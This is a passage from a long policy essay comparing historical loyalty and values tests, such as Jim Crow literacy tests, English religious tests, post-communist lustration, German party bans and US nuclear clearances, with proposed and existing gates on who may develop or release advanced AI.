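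Holmes had left open the possibility of suing for money, so Giles tried that. The Alabama courts held that if the registration rules were invalid, the registrars had no power to register him, so they had done him no harm. If the rules were valid, the registrars had acted like judges, so he couldn't sue them. In 1904 the Supreme Court let the decision stand.

### Oklahoma's twelve days

Black voters won an important U.S. Supreme Court case, *Guinn v. United States* (1915), after the federal government prosecuted two Oklahoma election officials for keeping Black citizens from voting. Oklahoma required voters to read and write a section of its constitution, but exempted anyone who could have voted on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. Chief Justice White could find no reason for choosing that date except that it came before 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination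 in voting. The Court struck down the exemption.

Chief Justice White treated literacy tests as lawful in themselves. The Court struck down Oklahoma's only because its wording could not be separated from the grandfather clause, which exempted most white voters. Other states could therefore keep their tests and let registrars favour white applicants informally.

Oklahoma quickly found a substitute for the illegal exemption. In February 1916 a special session of its legislature decided that everyone who had voted in 1914, when the exemption was still in use, would stay qualified. Everyone else who was eligible in 1916 had to register between 30 April and 11 May or lose the vote for life. People who were ill or away got a few extra weeks.

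A Black citizen named Lane missed the deadline, though the evidence conflicted on whether he had tried to register. Officials turned him away in October 1934, and he sued three of them for $5,000. He lost in two courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him in *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), overturning the twelve-day registration period after 23 years. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment forbids "sophisticated as well as simple-minded modes of discrimination".

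The Supreme Court unanimously upheld North Carolina's literacy test in *Lassiter v. Northampton County Board of Elections* (1959). Louise Lassiter had refused to take the test and challenged the law itself, so the justices had little evidence of how registrars used it. They accepted that a state might use such a test to discriminate, but required challengers to prove it. This was a defensible view of literacy tests in principle, but it meant Black southerners had to go back to collecting evidence one county at a time.

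### The test oaths of 1867

Courts had been more helpful to some former Confederates and people suspected of sympathising with them. In 1865 Missouri required voters, clergy, teachers and lawyers to swear that they had never supported the rebellion, even by expressing sympathy for it. A Catholic priest, John Cummings, preached without taking the oath and was fined $500. Congress required a similar oath from lawyers in the federal courts. That oath excluded Augustus Garland of Arkansas, who had sat in the Confederate Congress but had since received a presidential pardon.

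The Supreme Court ruled for both men by five votes to four in January 1867. Justice Field reasoned that much of what the oaths covered had nothing to do with fitness to preach or practise law, so the oaths punished past behaviour without a trial. The dissenters thought legislatures could reasonably demand loyalty from lawyers.

These cases were easier for the courts than Giles's. The oaths spelled out what people had to swear, so nobody had to prove how an examiner used his discretion. Garland wanted to practise before the Supreme Court, which could admit him directly. He also had a president's pardon, and one of his lawyers was a sitting US senator. Giles relied partly on money that the educator Booker T. Washington secretly arranged.

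But these victories did not restore anyone's vote. Missouri's supreme court upheld the oath for voters, and the oath ended only in 1870. The state's ruling Republicans had split over whether to keep it, and the people who could still vote then approved its repeal.

### Learning to pass

Preparation, Gibbons's other defence, helped some Black southerners. In 1957 activists on Johns Island, South Carolina, opened a "citizenship school" where adults learned to read well enough to register to vote, and other communities copied it. Black applicants in Webster Parish also did well while Winnice Clement used a multiple-choice test. Both examples support Gibbons, because people could learn what the test required.

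But even a university education might not help applicants if the examiner had discretion and wanted them to fail. A registrar in Forrest County, Mississippi, rejected six Black applicants with bachelor's degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. A federal court ordered the county's registrars to give Black applicants the same help as white applicants and overlook the same minor errors. Mississippi's legislature responded by banning help and requiring applicants to complete the form without errors. It also added a test of good morals, which applicants could not prepare for by studying.

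Preparing for any test of values differs from preparing for a test of knowledge. Someone who studies for a civics examination learns some civics, so the examination may do some good even if the people who wrote it meant to rig it, whereas someone who prepares for a loyalty test learns to sound loyal. England's stricter Dissenters could not prepare for the sacramental test without giving up the belief that kept them out of office.

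### How England repealed its tests

Unlike Giles, English Dissenters with enough property could vote and sit in the House of Commons. They used this influence to campaign for repeal in the 1780s. The Commons rejected repeal by only 20 votes in 1789, but by 189 the following year, after the French Revolution had made reform seem more dangerous.

Dissenters revived the campaign in the 1820s and organised petitions across the country. In February 1828 the Commons voted for Russell's motion by 237 to 193, against the government's wishes. Most members who supported it were Anglicans whom the test had never excluded. Wellington and Peel decided to stop opposing repeal, and Parliament repealed the sacramental test that spring.

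The repeal required officeholders to make a new declaration, promising not to use their positions to harm the established church. Most Dissenters could accept this, but the Lords added the words "upon the true faith of a Christian", which created a new obstacle for Jews.

Catholics, who faced separate oaths, still could not sit in Parliament. But many Irish Catholics could vote, and in July 1828 they elected the campaigner Daniel O'Connell in County Clare. The government feared widespread disorder if it kept him out, so in 1829 it persuaded Parliament to admit Catholics. Parliament also raised the property requirement for voting in Irish counties from 40 shillings to £10. This took the vote away from the tenants who had helped to end the exclusion, and cut the number of voters from about 216,000 to 37,000.

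### The Voting Rights Act

The southern tests ended after Congress stopped relying on lawsuits. Between 1957 and 1964 it had passed three laws that made voting cases easier to bring, but the cases remained slow and expensive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966) describes investigators spending up to 6,000 hours on the registration records for one case. The government had won all 26 completed cases about unfair voting tests in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi, yet Black registration in Louisiana rose only from 31.7% to 31.8% in nine years. Some officials who lost in court closed their registration offices or adopted new tests.

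Dallas County, Alabama, which includes Selma, had about 15,000 Black adults. After four years of litigation and two court findings of widespread discrimination, the number registered to vote had risen from 156 to 383.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 used a numerical trigger instead. Its strictest rules applied to any state or county that met both of these conditions:

- It had used a literacy, education, character or voucher test on 1 November 1964.
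- Fewer than half of its voting-age residents were registered on that date or voted in that month's presidential election.

Federal officials checked the two conditions, and nobody had to prove that a particular registrar was prejudiced. A state could not contest the officials' findings in court, but it could escape by persuading a federal court in Washington that it had not used its tests to discriminate in the previous five years. The Court later said this approach shifted the "advantage of time and inertia" to the victims (quoted in Eisenberg 1986, *South Carolina v. Katzenbach 383 U.S. 301 (1966)*).

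Places covered by the Act had to suspend their tests altogether, because a fair test for new applicants would have preserved the old favouritism, as in Louisiana. They also needed approval from the Attorney General or the Washington court before changing their voting rules, which made it harder to replace one unfair rule with another, as Oklahoma had done.

The federal government could also appoint outside examiners where local officials kept obstructing people. The examiners listed everyone who was qualified, and local officials had to add those names to the rolls. Anyone who challenged a listed voter needed sworn statements from two people with personal knowledge of the facts, and the voter could keep voting until the challenge was decided. These rules made mass challenges like those of Louisiana's Citizens' Councils much harder. By early 1966 examiners were working in 37 southern counties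 and parishes. Elsewhere the threat of examiners may have been enough, since the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found widespread compliance with the Act.

The trigger wrongly covered Alaska and a few western counties, which soon asked to be released. It missed Tennessee, Arkansas, Florida and Texas, which had no such tests but had sometimes kept Black people from voting in other ways. The Supreme Court accepted the trigger in 1966, reasoning that Congress could concentrate on the places where it had found the worst abuse. Justice Black, who dissented in part, objected to making states ask federal officials for permission to change their own laws.

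The Economic Policy Institute's *Black voter registration in selected southern states* compares Black registration shortly before and two years after the Act.

| State | March 1965 | September 1967 | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Under the trigger* | | | |
| Mississippi | 6.7% | 59.8% | 53.1 |
| Alabama | 19.3% | 51.6% | 32.3 |
| Louisiana | 31.6% | 58.9% | 27.3 |
| Georgia | 27.4% | 52.6% | 25.2 |
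| Virginia | 38.3% | 55.6% | 17.3 |
| South Carolina | 37.3% | 51.2% | 13.9 |
| *Partly under the trigger* | | | |
| North Carolina | 46.8% | 51.3% | 4.5 |
| *Not under the trigger* | | | |
| Arkansas | 40.4% | 62.8% | 22.4 |
| Florida | 51.2% | 63.6% | 12.4 |
| Texas | 53.1% | 61.6% | 8.5 |
| Tennessee | 69.5% | 71.7% | 2.2 |

Registration rose by an average of about 28 points in the six states fully under the trigger and 11 points in the four outside it. The first group started lower and had more room to improve, and Arkansas and Texas were also getting rid of their poll taxes, so the comparison isn't clean. But no other explanation seems likely to account for the rise in Mississippi, where registration had gone up by only two points in the decade before 1964.

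The improvement lasted. Davidson's *Voting Rights Act of 1965 and Its Amendments* reports that the gap between Black and white registration rates in seven southern states fell from 44.1 percentage points in 1965 to 5 in 1988. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Voting Rights Act of 1965* reports that the number of Black elected officials in the states the Act targeted rose from fewer than 100 to 963 in the Act's first decade.

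Some officials tried to weaken Black votes instead of preventing them, for example by replacing district elections with county-wide ones that white majorities could win. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that such changes also needed federal approval.

Congress kept renewing the trigger without using figures more recent than 1972, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could no longer use it to decide which places needed approval. Dinan notes in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* that Congress failed to update the trigger in the decade after the ruling. The ban on literacy tests, which Congress had extended to the whole country, did not depend on the trigger and remained in force.

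### Pressure from people who could still vote

In both England and the United States, the tests had not excluded most of the people who voted to repeal them. The House of Representatives passed the Voting Rights Act by 328 votes to 74 and the Senate by 79 to 18. Most of the legislators who voted for it came from states where southern registrars had no power. Millions of Black southerners had moved to northern and western cities, where they could vote, so many politicians outside the South had Black constituents to answer to.

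The excluded still had to put pressure on voters and legislators elsewhere, who had the power to act. By late 1964 the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, Martin Luther King's organisation, had decided to campaign in Selma to win a new federal law, according to the encyclopedia article *Voting Rights Act of 1965*. On 7 March 1965 state troopers and local police attacked peaceful marchers there, and television showed the violence to the country. President Johnson's officials were already preparing a bill, but the attack made it much harder to oppose.

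The failures also suggest that repeal depends on outside support, though two successful repeals can't show that it always does. Giles had no powerful allies in Alabama, and Congress was losing interest in protecting Black voters. Beijing can overrule Hong Kong's government, but it wrote the loyalty rules itself. A higher authority helps only if it has some reason to listen to the people the test excludes.

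### Does the same risk condemn other powers?

Gibbons argues that anyone who rejects voter examinations because they might be captured must also reject many powers that most people accept. A government could use a ban on misinformation to punish only its opponents' falsehoods, immigration controls to admit people who are likely to vote for it, and redistribution to tax its opponents until they move away. Gibbons considers whether voter examinations are worse because they threaten a basic right or because capture is more likely, and finds neither argument conclusive. He suggests that courts might be quicker to strike down a voter examination because it is so controversial.

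He is right that a risk of abuse can't settle the question alone, or governments could do almost nothing. But abuse of some powers is easier to reverse than abuse of others. Citizens who object to a captured tax can still vote against it. A government could use taxes or immigration to change the electorate, but this is slow and the results are uncertain. A rigged voting test can disqualify opponents before the next election. Limits on speech are a closer comparison, because a government can use them to silence criticism of the limits. They probably deserve some of the same suspicion.

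By this measure, a licence to develop AI would at first be safer than a voting test. A company that failed to get one would still have money, lobbyists and access to the courts, and Anthropic has already sued the US government over its treatment. Citizens could also vote for a government that promised to change the licensing rules. These protections would weaken if the licensed developers became powerful enough to ignore courts and elections. A captured test would then be as hard to remove as Alabama's was in 1903, and there might be no institution able to intervene as Congress did in 1965.

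## Screens that kept closer to their purpose

Louisiana's registrars and Iran's Guardian Council are well known because their tests went badly wrong. Few historians would study a test that turned away a few unsuitable people without scandal, so a list of scandals can't show how often values tests fail. Suppose a country has run 1,000 tests and its rulers captured 50 of them. If historians write about 40 of the captured tests and 10 of the others, 80% of the tests they cover were captured, although the true rate is 5%.

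The true rate could also be higher than the books suggest, because corrupt examiners, like Winnice Clement in Louisiana, often keep poor records. Nobody has a full list of values tests to draw a fair sample from.

Together, post-communist vetting, German party bans and American security clearances are a reasonable challenge to the pessimistic view, because each responded to a real danger and has serious defenders who can point to some success. But these cases aren't a fair sample either.

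### Vetting after communism

The new democracies of Central Europe inherited many officials who had secretly informed on their neighbours and colleagues. Informing had usually been legal, so courts couldn't punish it. Several countries instead checked public officials for links to the communist security services, a practice called lustration.

*Explaining Lustration in Eastern Europe* (Williams, Szczerbiak and Fowler, 2003) reports that supporters of lustration seldom appealed to justice. They argued that old networks might sabotage fragile institutions and that former secret policemen could blackmail officials with a hidden past. They offered no hard evidence, but the worry was reasonable because thousands of secret files had disappeared in late 1989 and nobody knew who had them.

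Czechoslovakia's 1991 law automatically barred former officers and agents of the security services from about 9,000 posts in the ministries, the army, the courts, state companies, state media and universities. It also barred anyone who had been a Communist Party official at district level or above, except in the reform year of 1968. By the early 2000s the authorities had screened more than 400,000 people and told about 3% of them that their names were on the informer rolls.

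The law listed both the posts it covered and the past activities that disqualified people from them, so examiners had little to interpret. It did not apply to seats in parliament, so voters could still elect former communists, and many did. A government could not use it to decide which of its opponents could run, as Iran's rulers do.

Poland's 1997 law required about 20,000 people, including ministers, judges, barristers and parliamentary candidates, to disclose whether they had worked for the security services. People who admitted it could keep their jobs or run for office, and voters could make up their own minds. Anyone a court found to have lied lost the right to hold such posts for ten years. This made the screen a conduct rule against lying rather than a test of a person's past.

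Both laws depended on files that secret policemen had written for their own purposes. Some officers may have exaggerated how many informers they had recruited, and the missing files may have covered the most useful informers. In 1992 Czechoslovakia's constitutional court struck out the loosest category of suspects, which included people the police had only considered recruiting. Jan Kavan, a former dissident and member of parliament, spent about five years clearing his name in court and later became Czech foreign minister.

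Gaps in the files could also lead a court to clear someone who had collaborated. In 2000 a Polish court accepted the statement of Lech Wałęsa, the former president and Solidarity leader, that he had not collaborated. In 2016 a folder turned up in the home of a late communist interior minister, and handwriting experts concluded that Wałęsa had agreed to inform in the early 1970s. He says the papers are forgeries.

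### How politicians used the vetting laws

Poland's worst abuse came before it had a vetting law. In 1992 the interior minister, Antoni Macierewicz, named 64 members of parliament as suspected collaborators, including many former dissidents. He himself doubted the reliability of his lists, but he delivered them the day before a confidence vote that the government expected to lose. The government fell anyway, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he had acted unlawfully. Williams and colleagues think episodes like this increased demand for a proper legal process in which people could answer the accusations.

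In Hungary, the number of posts subject to screening changed with the government. The first law, passed under a conservative government in 1994, covered 10,000 to 12,000 posts. A parliament dominated by the former communists cut that to between 500 and 1,000 in 1996, and a right-wing government raised it to between 7,000 and 8,000 in 2000. Each side could give respectable reasons for a number that also suited its supporters.

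Poland's law grew harsher as the communist period receded. In 2006 parliament extended the duty to make a declaration to hundreds of thousands of people, including journalists and academics, and the Constitutional Tribunal struck down much of the law the next year. The Law and Justice party returned to power in 2015 and began to bar former security officers and collaborators from some public offices even if they had told the truth. *Belated Retribution* (Krotoszyński, 2022) calls this a shift from clarifying history to retribution, and argues that it violates Poland's constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The danger of blackmail or sabotage should have shrunk as the old officers retired, so it explains the change poorly. Iraqi de-Baathification also outlasted its original purpose.

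The political scientist Monika Nalepa draws a different lesson from Poland in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (2020), arguing that selective enforcement of such measures can be linked to the erosion of democracy. This suggests that dealing with the past late and unevenly has dangers too. Unfinished vetting helped Law and Justice justify taking control of the courts, which it described as full of communist holdovers, although most Polish judges had begun their careers after 1989.

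### Did vetting improve government?

Lustration could improve government by ending blackmail. A retired secret policeman who knows that a member of parliament once informed for him can demand votes that protect his friends, and the member may obey to keep the secret. Once the public knows, the threat no longer works. Ang and Nalepa, in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that this frees politicians to respond to their voters. Lustration does this only if the disclosure is fairly complete, because anyone holding an undisclosed file can still use it for blackmail.

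In her 2022 book *After Authoritarianism*, Nalepa tested related ideas on countries around the world. She distinguished revealing secret collaborators from purging people whose service to the old regime was already public. Horne (2023), in a review also titled *After Authoritarianism*, reports that truth commissions were strongly associated with less corruption and weaker former elites. The results for lustration were positive, neutral or negative, depending on the statistical model. Purges could do harm by removing trained officials the state needed. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarises Nalepa's advice as using transparency widely and purges sparingly.

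Horne thinks some of the book's categories are unreliable. The book classifies Bulgaria as a narrow purge because of a law that mostly affected academics. But a Bulgarian commission has also exposed tens of thousands of collaborators since 2006, and it's impossible to tell from the data which measure had an effect. Czechoslovakia's law is also hard to classify, since it both revealed secret informers and removed known party officials.

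An experiment in *Lustration and Transitional Justice* (David, 2011) gives clearer evidence about public trust. In 2007, interviewers told roughly 3,000 people in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland a story about a Mr Novak, who had informed on his colleagues under communism and had recently got a job in a ministry. The story's ending varied at random in whether Novak confessed or denied informing, whether anyone published the details of his past, and whether the ministry dismissed him or kept him on. People then rated their trust in the ministry from 0 to 16.

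Trust averaged 8.6 when the ministry dismissed Novak and 5.7 when it kept him. A confession raised trust by about 0.9 points, and publishing his past had no statistically significant effect. A later analysis, *Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012), found that exposure reduced trust in the official himself, whereas confession increased it.

These findings favour the Czech approach more than Nalepa's do, but they measure public trust, and exposing an informer may end a blackmail threat even if the scandal doesn't increase that trust. The story also stated as fact that Novak had informed, so the experiment shows how people react to dismissals when the test is perfectly accurate. They might feel differently about a colleague who lost his job because of a doubtful entry in a police file.

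### The argument for excluding democracy's enemies

Lustration screened people for what they had done under a previous regime. It is harder to decide what to do about people who may destroy democracy in the future. Fascist parties used free speech, elections and seats in parliament to gain power, then abolished all three. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had fled to the United States, gave the classic answer that democracies should become "militant" and restrict such parties before they could win, even if this meant limiting some basic rights for a time.

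The argument depends on the fact that voters can reverse most mistakes at the next election, but may not get another election if they choose a party that abolishes them. That majority would then have denied every later majority the choice. The case for screening the future controllers of advanced AI rests on the same difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen disagreed, writing in 1932, as the Weimar Republic was collapsing, that a democracy that defends itself against the will of the majority has already stopped being one. Later critics add that somebody has to decide who counts as an enemy, and that there is no neutral way to decide. In Estonia, for example, Konstantin Päts declared a state of emergency in 1934 to stop a far-right movement that was likely to win the coming elections. He arrested its leaders, postponed the elections and then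 banned all political parties.

It is also unclear whether stronger laws would have saved the Weimar Republic. German authorities banned the Nazi party after its failed coup in 1923, and in 1932 they banned its paramilitary force, but lifted both bans. They already had the legal power to act but lacked the will to keep using it.

Some of Loewenstein's successors accept his conclusion in a narrower form. The political theorist Alexander Kirshner holds that even opponents of democracy have a right to take part in politics. He thinks a state may restrict them only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, and should treat each restriction as a real loss. Restrictions would then depend on what a party is doing rather than what it believes.

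### How Germany bans parties

German law has moved in the same direction. The constitution allows a ban on parties that seek to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order", meaning human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The federal government or either house of parliament can apply for a ban, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. Six of the eight judges hearing the case have to agree.

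Each house of parliament elects half the judges by a two-thirds majority, so a governing party usually needs its rivals' consent. Judges serve a single term of up to twelve years, so they can't win reappointment by pleasing anyone. These rules make capture through selection much harder than in Iran or Hong Kong.

The court has banned two parties in 75 years, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026): a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote in the previous federal election, but the court held at the time that a party's lack of prospects did not protect it from a ban.

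The first attempt to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) collapsed in 2003 because the state had paid informants among the party's leaders. The judges could not be sure which of the party's statements were its own. On the second attempt, the authorities had to show that they had stopped using informants in the party's leadership before announcing the case.

That attempt also failed, in 2017. The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was working systematically towards it. But the party had fewer than 6,000 members, no seats in any state parliament and no realistic chance of success. The judges unanimously refused the ban, ruling that a ban cannot be used to prohibit an ideology and that a party must act on its aims with some possibility of achieving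 them. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, calls this a clear departure from earlier case law. The Communist Party, banned in 1956, would probably have survived under the new test.

The new rule protects harmless eccentrics, but it means that the state can't act until a party is fairly strong. By then, a ban would deprive many voters of their choice. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a partly far-right party, won 43% of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. That June, a civil rights group had published a report arguing that the evidence was strong enough for a ban, and more than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars then urged parliament and the government to apply for one, according to the International Bar Association's *Rule of law*. Nobody had applied by early December. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the court, thinks an application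 would be unwise and would fail, according to n-tv's *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte* (2026).

The two-thirds rule for appointing judges stops the government from packing the court, but it could become a weakness if the AfD kept growing. A party with more than a third of the seats in a house of parliament can block that house's candidates, so the court's opponents could use the rule to obstruct the court.

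Germany's record is good evidence that a state can hold this power for decades without using it against ordinary rivals. It is weaker evidence that the power has protected democracy, because prosperity, stable coalitions and the memory of Nazism might have been enough to do that.

### The 1972 decree against radicals

West Germany used a much looser test for public employees. On 28 January 1972, Chancellor Willy Brandt and the state premiers adopted a resolution, which became known as the Radicals Decree, to enforce a rule that officials must guarantee to defend the democratic order at all times. Public employers began routinely asking the domestic intelligence service about every applicant, including would-be teachers, postal workers and train drivers.

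The case for some such rule was strong. Many judges and civil servants had been hostile to the Weimar Republic and helped undermine it. In the early 1970s a left-wing terrorist group, the Red Army Faction, was robbing banks and planting bombs.

But the decree reached far beyond terrorists. Statewatch's *Germany* explains that employers were to doubt the loyalty of any applicant who belonged to an organisation with unconstitutional aims, and that such doubts normally justified a refusal. So the applicant had to dispel them. The organisation could be a legal party that the Constitutional Court had never considered banning. In a 1978 case described in *Radikalenabwehr im öffentlichen Dienst* (2023), the intelligence service reported that a trainee teacher had belonged to a communist student group and signed a resolution calling for the release of prisoners.

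Official figures for the period from the start of 1973 to mid-1975, which the World Socialist Web Site (2023) quotes, allow a rough estimate of how selective the checks were:

| Stage | People | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries to the intelligence services | 450,000 | 100% |
| Cases with incriminating information | 5,700 | 1.3% |
| Applicants refused | 328 | 0.07% |

One scholar estimated that the services carried out about 3.5 million checks while the decree was in force. The government told the International Labour Organization that 1,250 applicants had been refused and 265 employees dismissed. Most of those dismissed were teachers. These figures leave out students who avoided certain meetings and petitions because they hoped to teach. Rejected applicants could sue, but their cases often took years, and the applicants had no job in the meantime.

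The federal government changed course in 1976, a year after the Constitutional Court upheld the duty of loyalty. Its new principles, revised in 1979, presumed that applicants were loyal. Officials could consult the intelligence services only if they had specific grounds to doubt an applicant's loyalty, and only once they intended to hire the applicant and had checked every other requirement. The states abandoned routine checks one by one, the last in 1991.

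In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by ten votes to nine, that Germany had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a language teacher dismissed for being active in the German Communist Party. Nobody had shown that she tried to indoctrinate her pupils. The court accepted that a state may demand loyalty from its officials, but thought dismissing her was out of proportion to any danger.

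Later official judgements have mostly been critical. Brandt himself called the decree a mistake. Lower Saxony appointed a commissioner to document its effects, whose findings appeared in *Berufsverbote in Niedersachsen 1972* (Rübke, 2018). Berlin's parliament expressed regret in 2021. The federal government has been more reserved. It told parliament in 2022, in *Aufarbeitung und Entschädigung für erlittenes Unrecht durch den sogenannten Radikalenerlass*, that it planned no further steps towards rehabilitation or compensation. It also said it had no figures for checks and refusals in the federal administration because nobody had kept statistics, so it can't find out whether the refusals achieved anything.

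The loyalty rule has recently returned to electoral politics because it covers full-time mayors, who are civil servants in Germany. In 2025 an election committee in Ludwigshafen that included members of rival parties barred an AfD politician from running for mayor because it doubted his loyalty to the constitution. The authorities in Lower Saxony excluded AfD candidates from local elections in 2026, and Papier warned of a small-scale party ban, according to *Ex-Verfassungsrichter warnt vor kleinem Parteiverbot der AfD* (2026). Some of these candidates may well be unfit for office, but a committee can exclude them one at a time without meeting the Constitutional Court's standard for excluding their party.

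### Clearances for nuclear secrets

Security clearances are the closest precedent for deciding who gets access to a dangerous technology. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the FBI to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people who would work with nuclear secrets. The United States still uses this explicit test of values.

During the Second World War, screening failed to stop several Soviet spies from joining the American atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, came with the British team. British intelligence had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on that clearance. Theodore Hall, another physicist, arrived at the Los Alamos laboratory at 18 and offered secrets to the Soviet Union only after several months there, so a check on his intentions at the start might have found nothing.

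The same screen almost excluded the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. He had supported left-wing causes in the 1930s, and his wife, his brother and a former girlfriend had all been communists. Army security officers did not want to clear him, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, overruled them in 1943 because he considered Oppenheimer essential. A strict test of associations would have excluded Oppenheimer and still admitted Hall.

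Clearances probably prevented some leaks. Spies with obvious foreign ties had to find someone else who could get inside, and the investigations gave security officers a reason to watch people. In 1944 they saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, meeting a Soviet agent. The army called him up and sent him to a remote northern post. That success came more from watching what he did than from judging his character. Nobody can count the people screening deterred, and guards, locks and the division of secrets among many workers also helped prevent leaks.

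A separate American programme for people who handle nuclear weapons relies more on conduct. Supervisors and doctors watch for drug use, heavy drinking, negligence and signs of mental illness. They can remove someone at any time, and someone who recovers can return. In 1975 the programme covered about 120,000 people and removed roughly 5,000, most often for drug use. These removals don't prove that the programme prevented any accidents, but a drunk or careless guard is clearly dangerous.

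### The Oppenheimer case

After the war Oppenheimer became an influential government adviser and opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission reviewed his past in 1947 and let him keep his security clearance. In December 1953 the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who strongly supported the bomb and disliked Oppenheimer, told him his clearance was suspended.

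The charges against Oppenheimer covered his old communist associations and his resistance to the hydrogen bomb. The most serious charge concerned his conduct. In 1943 he had told security officers a false story about a friend who had approached him on behalf of Soviet contacts, and he admitted that he had lied. A reasonable examiner could have held this against him, but the Commission had known about the incident when it cleared him in 1947.

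The hearing in 1954 was unfair in several ways. Before it began, the three board members spent a week reading the FBI's file with the Commission's lawyer. Oppenheimer's lawyer had no clearance, so he could not see much of the evidence. The FBI had also tapped Oppenheimer's phone and passed on information about his talks with his lawyers.

The board found him loyal but voted two to one against him. The Commission agreed by four to one, citing "fundamental defects" in his character. It ruled on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract and clearance were due to expire, which suggests that it wanted to do more than keep him away from secrets.

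In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, annulled the decision, saying that the process had been flawed and had broken the Commission's own rules. She did not hold a new inquiry into whether Oppenheimer had deserved a clearance. He had died in 1967, so the annulment, which came 68 years after the decision, was useful mainly as a warning.

### Gay employees and blackmail

A 1953 order by President Eisenhower listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for judging federal employees to be security risks. Historians estimate that between 5,000 and 10,000 gay men and lesbians lost government jobs in this period, many of whom had no access to secrets. The official reason was that foreign spies could blackmail them.

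The policy made the risk of blackmail worse, because a gay official threatened with exposure by a spy would lose their career by reporting the threat. Poland's disclosure law, by contrast, let people keep their jobs if they revealed their secret, so that nobody could use it against them.

The evidence for the danger was also thin. A US Senate inquiry in 1950 relied heavily on the story of an Austrian officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. A 1957 Navy report found no good evidence that gay people were a greater risk, and the Navy kept it secret for almost twenty years. A 1991 Defense Department study found that six of 117 Americans known to have spied since 1945 were gay, and none of the six seems to have spied because of blackmail over being gay.

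In 1995 President Clinton banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting security clearances, and gave most people who were refused one a written explanation and a right to appeal within the government. The courts still rarely question the merits of a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance. That leaves presidents with a great deal of power over individuals. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 former officials. Most had signed a letter before the 2020 election suggesting that a story damaging to his opponent might be Russian disinformation.

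### Comparing the cases

The table describes each system as it worked at the date given.

| System | What counts against someone | Duration | Who must prove the case | Reasons given | Who chooses the examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak vetting, 1991 | Past rank or an entry in police files | Law set to expire after five years | Applicant needs a certificate, but can sue | Yes | The government |
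| Polish vetting, 1997 | Lying about past collaboration | Ten years | The state | Yes | Senior judges |
| German party bans, 2017 | Organised action with some chance of success | No limit | The state | Yes, in public | Both houses of parliament, by two-thirds votes |
| West German decree, 1972 | Memberships and views | No limit | In effect, the applicant | Usually | The public employer |
| US nuclear clearances, 1954 | Character, associations and loyalty | No limit | In effect, the holder | Partly, with some evidence secret | A commission that the president appoints |

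Poland's 1997 system and the German party bans stayed closest to their purpose. Both examined acts and required the state to prove its case. The decree and the Oppenheimer hearing examined opinions and associations and put the burden of proof on the individual, and both governments later disowned or abandoned much of what they had done. Czechoslovakia's law falls in between. It used facts about the past, but some of them were unreliable, and a person's rank was weak evidence of their intentions.

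Five cases can't show which feature made the difference, because the good features tend to occur together. A country with independent courts is more likely to give reasons, demand proof and share appointments, and it might have treated people fairly even with a worse rule. The dangers also differed. Refusing to ban the NPD was easy because the party was weak, while the Atomic Energy Commission worked during an arms race. Even the randomised trial in Gujarat could not fully separate the effects of its changes.

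Comparisons within one country are more useful, since they hold its courts and political culture roughly constant. West Germany had the same constitution and Constitutional Court in 1972 and 1976, yet its loyalty checks became much narrower once the federal government presumed that applicants were loyal and required specific grounds for doubt. This suggests that the burden of proof matters, although the government also ended routine checks at the same time, and fear of terrorism changed over the period. Poland's experience after 2015 suggests that basing a test on acts is valuable but easy to undo, because a new majority could add beliefs or old associations back into the law.

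Some features that seem protective made little difference. Oppenheimer received a detailed letter of charges, but it did not help him much because his lawyer couldn't see the evidence. Czechoslovakia's law was the only one of the five with an expiry date, but the Czech parliament extended it in 1995 and made it permanent in 2000. An expiry date is a weak safeguard if the people who benefit from a test can vote to renew it.

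## Gates on AI in operation in 2025 and 2026

Governments and AI companies already decide who may release, sell or use some advanced models. US officials review the most capable models before release, and the Pentagon has banned one developer's products from its systems. China tests chatbots' political answers before the public can use them. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who may use their best tools for finding software flaws. Several of these gates depend on whether an official or a company trusts the applicant, though none requires an oath.

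### Review before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a review in four steps:

1. Security agencies build a secret test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
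3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order says this framework is voluntary and creates no licensing or permit requirement. It also gives no one a right to enforce it against the government, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot appeal under the order.

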